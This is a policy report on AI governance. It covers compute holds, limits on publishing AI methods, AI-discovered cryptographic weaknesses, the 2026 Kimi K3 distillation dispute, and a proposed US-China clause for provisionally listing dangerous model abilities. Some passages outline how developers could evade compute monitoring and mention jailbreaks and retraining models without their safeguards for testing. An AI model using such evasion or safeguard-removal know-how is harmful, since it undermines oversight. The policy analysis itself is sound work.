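Many critics also say that no government has the political will for such an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that this is true now, but MIRI replies that a crisis or near miss can change that suddenly. MIRI may be right, and a government could build parts of the system in the meantime, such as a register of large computing clusters.

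### Ways around a compute hold

The pseudoephedrine limits worked well at first. The number of methamphetamine laboratories that American police found fell by well over half between 2004 and 2007, but then it rose again. The US Government Accountability Office explained in 2013 that people were each buying the legal amount and pooling it, and that makers had adopted a simpler method that needed only a small quantity. AI developers could respond to a compute hold in similar ways.

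#### Many small clusters

A developer could split a run among clusters that are each too small to need monitoring. Twenty clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months if working apart didn't slow them down. The hardware would cost about $10 million. The K3-sized run would take nearly 450 such clusters.

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It used up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight H100s, spread across three continents. By the usual formula, the run took 6 × 10²² operations, six times the level at which MIRI would require approval, but each machine was at most half the size of the smallest cluster that would need monitoring.

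The earlier draft treats chips that work on one task as a single cluster wherever they are, so a run like this would be illegal. The difficulty is detecting it. An authority could watch for many purchases just under the limit or for steady traffic between small sites, and cloud companies could report customers who rent many machines at once. These measures would probably catch a run spread over hundreds of sites. Twenty sites would be much harder to find, although 10²⁴ operations is less than a twentieth of what a model like K3 seems to need.

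#### More efficient algorithms

An authority can keep lowering a threshold as training requires less computation, but each reduction covers more universities and small companies, and eventually the dangerous run would fit on 16 chips. MIRI therefore also wants to restrict research into distributed training and into methods that greatly reduce the computation needed. A lasting hold on training runs depends on also holding back the publication of such methods.

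#### Abilities that appear after the main training

MIRI's lower cap on further training partly restricts the skills that developers can add through reinforcement learning. Under that cap of 10²³ operations, a developer could still train K3 on about 160 billion more tokens, which may be plenty for a narrow skill such as hacking.

Memory helps a little here, because sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, less than K3's uncompressed size of 1,560 gigabytes. But the H200 has much more memory and would still count as one H100-equivalent, because its rated speed is the same. Sixteen H200s can run K3 and would stay just within the limit. Training needs considerably more memory than running a model, but a developer can reduce this need by changing only a small part of the weights. A drafter should therefore count memory as well as speed.

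Some abilities need no further training. A user may find a better way to prompt a model or connect it to new tools, and the earlier draft explicitly excludes prompting from its definition of training methods. A compute hold could not have helped with GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, which researchers discovered only after the weights were public.

### Why a method is harder to list than a model

A method is harder to list than a model's weights, which an authority could at least identify as a file. Someone can explain a method in a few pages or a conversation, and a small change to it produces a method that the list does not name. In the United States, a compulsory hold on a research paper would also be a clear case of prior restraint.

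Other people can find the same idea independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of encryption that lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented it again in 1977, and it became known as RSA after their initials. By the time GCHQ revealed Cocks's work twenty years later, RSA was protecting much of the internet.

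A list entry can also advertise the method it is supposed to suppress. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to do this, but did not publish the details. 130 days later, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a paper describing its own training method. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, but every competitor could learn from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked. An official notice naming a dangerous technique would give competitors the same information, and would also show them that a government took the technique seriously.

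The authority could avoid this by listing a broad class. The research MIRI would restrict includes distributed training and more efficient AI chips, which are so well known that naming them reveals nothing. But a class that broad also covers a lot of harmless work. MIRI tries to limit this by expressly permitting narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, and by dividing restricted research into a part that the agency would review and a part that would be prohibited. One of its precedents is the American law on nuclear secrets, under which information about weapons is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. But that law applies to a subject with few civilian researchers, while a whole industry works on improving AI training.

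The authority could keep a listed method secret by sending the precise entry only to people who already know the method. American patent law works roughly this way. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order an applicant to keep an invention secret for a year at a time, and the applicant can claim compensation. The government learns of the invention from the application, so it doesn't have to publish a description to find out who has it. AI researchers seldom need a patent before they publish, so a similar rule for AI would need a separate duty to report.

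### The dispute over AI and cryptography

In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the American government had asked AI companies to pause research on mathematics that could help break encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States and protects its military networks. Some officials feared that China would steal the work.

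Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who say all three companies paused. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had largely stopped in November. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied. The NSA is also considering further restrictions, under which researchers would need security clearances for sensitive work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements.

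In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The statement did not mention a pause, but the companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

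So the companies accept a publication hold. The dispute is mainly about whether the research should stop. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for her work on cryptography. She argues that people trust a code because experts have tried and failed to break it, and that a mathematical discovery can't be contained within a border or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her position is common among cryptographers. The joint statement cites her argument with approval. Sam Altman sounded more willing to defer to officials when he said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

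The NSA has a better historical case than its critics allow, because the United States once kept a mathematical method secret for well over a decade. In the 1970s IBM designed an encryption standard for the American government and discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack many codes. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in 1990, about 16 years after IBM knew of it. Because of the secrecy, other people went on designing codes that the technique could break, including FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987.

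It probably could not do so today. Few people outside governments worked on codes in the 1970s, but two companies have just independently found serious weaknesses within months. One of Reuters' sources pointed to estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, while the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Such a pause could use up most of the American lead and leave defenders less informed about which systems are at risk. Requiring clearances would make this worse, since AI companies employ many foreign cryptographers, and some could lose access to their own work.

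The NSA also has an obvious conflict of interest, because a code-breaking agency benefits from a weakness that nobody else knows about. But on December 2 it urged the operators of sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum encryption faster, which is evidence against the most suspicious reading of its motives. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency's guidance told operators to remove several common encryption methods, without saying that anyone has broken them. This is a sensible way to warn people while revealing little, though foreign researchers can also read the guidance and now know that there is something to find.

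### The H5N1 influenza papers

Biologists had a similar argument in 2011, after Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

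In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board had no power to forbid publication. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments of this kind, to give governments and scientists time to discuss the risks.

The plan to remove the details soon failed. Health officials wanted to know the mutations so that they could watch for them in wild birds, and nobody found a practical way to give the full papers only to people who needed them. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in September. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The advisory board reversed its position in March, after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the benefits. It voted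 unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent the revised paper to *Science*, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The publication hold lasted about five or six months and ended with nearly everything published. The research moratorium lasted just over a year instead of 60 days, since the researchers had set no conditions for ending it. The delay gave governments time to write rules. In March 2012 the United States adopted a policy for reviewing dangerous research on 15 pathogens and toxins, and in early 2013 it set out how officials would decide whether to fund further experiments of this type. The rules left much unsettled, and in 2014 the government paused funding for similar work. The delay did not produce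 a vaccine or any other new defence in time for publication.

### When delay has bought useful time

Delay has worked best when a few identifiable people could fix the problem before anyone else found it. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Attackers could have used it to send people to fake websites. Kaminsky told the main software makers in secret, and they released fixes together on July 8. He planned to explain the flaw in August, but other researchers worked it out and the details leaked 13 days after the release. By then, anyone who had installed the fix was much safer.

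A rough calculation shows how quickly such a secret can expire. Suppose that k other groups are looking for the same thing and that each would take m months on average to find it, with the same chance of success every month. The chance that nobody finds it within t months is

P = e^(−kt/m)

If one group would take 12 months on average to discover the secret, the chance that it stays secret for three months is 78%. With four such groups, the chance is 37% for three months and about 10% for seven. Leaks and theft would lower these chances further.

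The cryptographic repairs will take much longer than three months. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, and the government's deadlines for its most important systems are in 2030 and 2031. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the federal standards agency may retire older methods sooner and that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one older type of digital signature. A publication hold might last long enough for the most urgent of these changes, but not for the whole transition. It also cannot protect messages that spies have already recorded and plan to decrypt later.

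Secrecy can last longer if using the idea takes a lot of equipment. In 1940 American physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission, including measurements showing that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists tested less pure graphite, concluded that it would not work, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them, and Germany lacked the industry for a bomb in any case. Withholding the papers also drew attention to the work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

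If breaking a common code still takes enormous computing power, the companies' findings may resemble fission more than Kaminsky's flaw. Defenders would then have more time, and monitoring large computing clusters could help protect the secret.

Anthropic is withholding only the findings that affect systems people rely on now, and a legal rule could reasonably use the same test for a publication hold. In July 2026 Anthropic published two new attacks, described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected a system in use. In November it published results on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum standards, after showing them to outside cryptographers and the government. The rule could also require whoever imposes a hold to state in confidence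 who will make the repairs and by what date they expect to finish.

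## Writing a provisional rule that works across borders

A hold works only if some government has power over the developer. American officials had little power over Moonshot, a Chinese developer that launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Caixin Global reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned the next day of financial sanctions and of the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts a company's access to American technology. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge on July 27, and Moonshot published the weights late that day.

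### The accusation against Moonshot

Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation and switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such servers in Thailand, probably for training. AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already said in February that it had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and that hundreds of fraudulent accounts had targeted skills such as reasoning and coding.

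But Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). The dates also make his claim less likely, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days before K3's launch. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who joked that the company had trained a new frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". The employee counted from Fable 5's return on July 1 and left out its three days on sale in June, but three more days hardly weaken his point.

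Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers mostly use another model's answers at an early stage, when they train their own model to imitate around a million worked examples. A long process of filtering, further training and reinforcement learning follows. He concludes that, with so little time, Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher.

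A weaker charge is more plausible. Moonshot probably learned something from older Claude models and little or nothing from Fable 5. If an imitation set needs about a million examples, the 3.4 million exchanges with those older models could have filled one, although many may have been useless for training. Anthropic counted the exchanges itself and has a commercial interest in the result. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a later Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with another company, Z.ai, who says that better safeguards against distillation have helped delay its next flagship model. Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to, but it apparently still matters to Z.ai.

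Moonshot credited K3's performance to changes in the model's architecture, which could be true even if Moonshot also distilled Claude. In its reply, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, the Chinese ministry pointed to the "extremely short interval" between the American and Chinese releases and said that many American companies distil Chinese models. Some experts objected that distillation could not be theft because nobody holds copyright in a model's answers.

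None of this affects how dangerous K3 is, because a model that can break into a hospital's network can do the same harm whether its developer copied the skill or invented it.

### What could have happened in 11 days

Kratsios and Bessent threatened Moonshot over how it had built K3. In their reported statements, they did not ask it to keep the weights private, and delaying the release would not have addressed their complaint. Moonshot published the weights even though it had a lot to lose. It was reportedly considering a share sale in Hong Kong and a funding round that could value it at more than $30 billion.

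Moonshot also had a reason to hurry. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it did not have enough computers to meet demand. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that when a company short of computers publishes a model's weights, others can run the model on their own hardware. The threats may have made the release more urgent, because a blacklisted company might lose the help of American websites and cloud companies.

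Only the Chinese government could have ordered Moonshot to wait, and it had been considering such orders. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report from about July 8 that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. One option was to bar public release. On July 17 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but he also called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

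If the two governments had already agreed on a 30-day standstill starting with Moonshot's announcement, the weights would have stayed private until August 15 unless testers cleared the model sooner. British and American testers could only use the hosted version, but during a standstill, Chinese testers working on Moonshot's premises could have retrained K3 without its safeguards and shared the scores.

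The governments would probably have cleared K3's release, since K3 did far worse than the best American models on the joint hacking test. If the scores had been reversed, a standstill would have let the governments stop the release. The American threats could not do that, and they would have been the same for a harmless model.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After a May summit in Beijing, Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. A hold on weights has a similar purpose, since both governments can already build or buy such models and criminals mostly cannot. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) called open-weight models an "unusually promising" subject for coordination,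 as long as neither side used it to score points. The dispute over K3 began a month later.

Expectations for the first talks were low. In July, an expert quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. At a summit in Washington in late September, they agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, with a meeting by November, and to open a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The Chinese statement was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A commentary from Tsinghua CISS,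 a security institute at a Beijing university, criticizes China for not publishing a clear agenda of its own and for leaving the United States to propose many of the topics.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. It also reports that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

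The two governments have announced nothing that obliges either to warn the other about a coming open-weight release or to delay one. They could use the incident channel for such warnings if they agreed to treat the planned release of a very capable model as an incident. China would have information to share because Announcement No. 48 requires its developers to register. The United States would have much less because its voluntary review reportedly exempts American open-weight models.

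### An illustrative clause

International drug law already has a procedure for provisional listing. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a United Nations commission can require every country that has joined the treaty to apply the main controls to a new substance while the commission considers a permanent decision. Countries do not have to negotiate a new agreement for each substance, because they accepted this procedure when they joined.

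The clause below applies the same idea to AI. It is original to this report, and no government has proposed it. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Choice | Provision |
|---|---|
| Item listed | An ability, defined by a score on a shared test, in any model that reaches the score |
| Form covered | Unpublished weights, with a separate rule for hosted access |
| Notice | Required before a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, counting later training, with a lower limit for biology |
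| Standstill | 30 days from a complete notice, or until testers clear the model |
| Evidence | After retraining without safeguards, the model reaches the score and beats every public open-weight model by at least 10 percentage points |
| Effect | No developer in a member state may publish weights with the ability, from the hour of the listing |
| Hosted access | Continues unless the safeguards fail, in which case a government can restrict it for up to 21 days |
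| Lapse | After 180 days, unless new tests support an extension |
| Confidentiality | Public summary and dates, with test tasks and working attacks kept secret |
| Outside states | Websites and cloud companies in member states may not distribute a listed model or sell access to it |

The clause lists an ability rather than a specific model because an entry that named K3 would not have covered K3.1 Pro. For hacking, the parties might set the score at 70% on a test like the joint one, just below the American average in July.

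Neither country is likely to let the other's officials examine its developers' weights. Instead, each could retrain and test its own companies' models on the same set of tasks, and give the other's testers hosted access for at least 14 days of the standstill. If one government reported a suspiciously low score, the other would have some evidence of its own to compare it with. Hosted tests cannot reveal everything that retraining would, so a government could still hide a moderate danger, and would have a motive to if the model belonged to a national champion.

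The 10-point margin keeps the parties from holding a model that adds little to what anyone can download. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro would not have been listed even without filtering, because it scored less than five points above an open model from DeepSeek. But developers could increase capabilities in small steps, so that each release looks harmless compared with the last. The parties could limit this by measuring the margin from the best open model of six months earlier, though they would then sometimes hold a model that is barely new.

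In the United States, a listing that takes effect at once would still need the court procedure described for deployment holds, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. If an American judge lifted a hold, China would presumably consider its own developers free of it too.

A 30-day standstill that holds only the weights would hurt a small developer more than Google, because a developer short of computers, as Moonshot is, may be unable to serve its customers alone. The clause could let such a developer hand the weights to a few named cloud companies that have secure servers and agree to guard them. This adds some risk of a leak, but much less than giving the weights to a long list of individuals. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and somebody leaked them within about a week.

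Confidentiality is harder to maintain between rival states than inside one country. Both governments employ hackers, who would find a test result useful if it included a working attack on unpatched software. The parties should therefore exchange only scores, and test with flaws that have already been patched. If testers discover a new flaw, they should tell the software's owner before they tell the other government.

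### Three test cases

#### A hosted model, three days after launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the US government acted on the reported jailbreak on June 12. Under the clause, testers would first have checked whether the safeguards had failed in a way that gave users the listed ability. Given a few days, they might have finished by June 16. Since weaker models could do everything described in the report, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online.

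If the report had described a universal jailbreak, the government could have suspended the service on June 12 while it checked the report. The suspension would have lapsed 21 days later, on July 3. That would have been just long enough, since Anthropic had its new classifier ready by the end of June.

The international clause would apply to all customers, so Anthropic would not have had to check anyone's nationality. A Chinese company selling the same ability would face the same test, so customers could not simply switch to its service. But an attacker could still move to a hosted service in a country outside the treaty, and the clause could not recall answers that people had already saved.

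#### An open release, 11 days ahead

To publish K3 on July 27, Moonshot would have had to give complete notice by June 27, almost three weeks before the launch. If it had given notice only on July 16, the standstill would have run to August 15. But a 7-day test would have ended on July 23. With K3's actual scores, testers could have cleared it that day, and Moonshot could have published on schedule.

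Suppose instead that K3 had scored 76% after retraining. The listing would have taken effect on July 23, four days before the planned release, and lapsed on January 19, 2027. It would also have covered K3.1 Pro in November if that model had the same ability. Defenders could have used the hosted version for nearly six months to find and repair flaws.

The clause works best here because the developer is known, the weights are still private, and the government that controls the developer has agreed to act. It could still fail if the testers miss something. For example, a 30-day standstill would probably not have revealed GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. A 60-day test would have run until September 14, a month after the standstill ended.

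If China stayed outside the treaty, Moonshot could ignore the procedure. As in July, the American government would have the power to restrict websites and cloud companies at home but not to delay the release.

#### A method, without warning

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a university group posts a paper describing a new way to train models to write exploits. The group didn't have to give notice, because the clause covers weights, not papers. By the next morning, researchers everywhere have read it. Testers reproduce the result by March 8, and the parties list the capability that day.

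The value of the listing depends on how large a training run the method needs. If it works only in a run as large as the estimate for K3, 7,000 chips would take about 90 days, and the first new model could not be ready before May 30. By the window formula, the listing would be in force 83 days before then. Developers in member states could train with the method but not publish the weights, and the rule would last until September 4 unless the parties extended it.

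If somebody can apply the method to K3 itself on a few rented machines, the clause fails. The base model and the paper are public, and the person doing the training may be anonymous and would not need help from a country outside the treaty. The parties could remove the modified models from large websites and warn software companies, but neither step requires a treaty.

Adding papers to the list would bring back all the problems of a publication hold. It would be more useful to ask researchers to tell the testers about such a method before they post it, as security researchers usually do with software flaws.

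### Releases from outside the treaty

A single developer outside the treaty can undo a hold on weights by publishing a comparable model. How likely this is depends on how many such developers there are and how far behind they are. The table applies the formula from the secret-methods calculation to invented developer counts and average times.

| Developers outside the treaty | Average time each needs | Chance of no outside release in 30 days | Chance of no outside release in 180 days |
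|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24 months | 96% | 78% |
| Three | 24 months | 88% | 47% |
| Four | 12 months | 72% | 14% |

The last row roughly represents a treaty without China. The first outside release would come after three months on average, close to the gap researchers have measured between open and closed models. Even then, a 30-day standstill would usually end before an outside release, but a 180-day listing would rarely last its full term. The first two rows are closer to a treaty that includes the United States and China but leaves out a few countries with weaker developers.

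A country might also stay outside to attract companies that want to publish without waiting. The clause should therefore cover developers as well as uploads, and apply to any company that has its headquarters in a member state or trains the model there, even if a foreign subsidiary posts the file. A company could still move its staff and training abroad, but that takes much longer than 30 days.

Once an outside developer has published a comparable model, a continued ban mostly punishes developers who obeyed it. The parties should then review the listing within two weeks and normally let the ban on publication end. The restrictions on websites and cloud companies could continue for a while if tests showed these restrictions still kept the model from many attackers, especially for a model as large as K3.

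Member states also have some influence over outside developers before a release. On November 19, 2026, an American rule took effect that requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to The Business Times. Z.ai had hoped to release its delayed model, GLM-5.5, by the end of the year, but the rule could push it into 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed sources a week after the rule took effect, and Chinese companies have a reason to complain loudly about it. Restrictions on chips also do not stop every release. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones.

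CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) proposes using this kind of pressure to "go on offense" against Chinese developers. Real safety concerns support this. In government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. If no agreement is possible, slowing the next Chinese model gives defenders more time. But a policy meant to weaken China's developers gives Beijing little reason to hold their releases at Washington's request.

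The same pressure could support a treaty if outside developers could avoid it by cooperating. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. That gave countries a reason to join, and eventually all of them did. For AI, the parties could offer chips and cloud access to any developer that gives 30 days' notice and accepts the tests, whether or not its government has signed. Moonshot might well have taken that offer in July, when it was short of computers. The offer will lose value as Huawei's chips improve, so it would be easier to negotiate now than in a few years.
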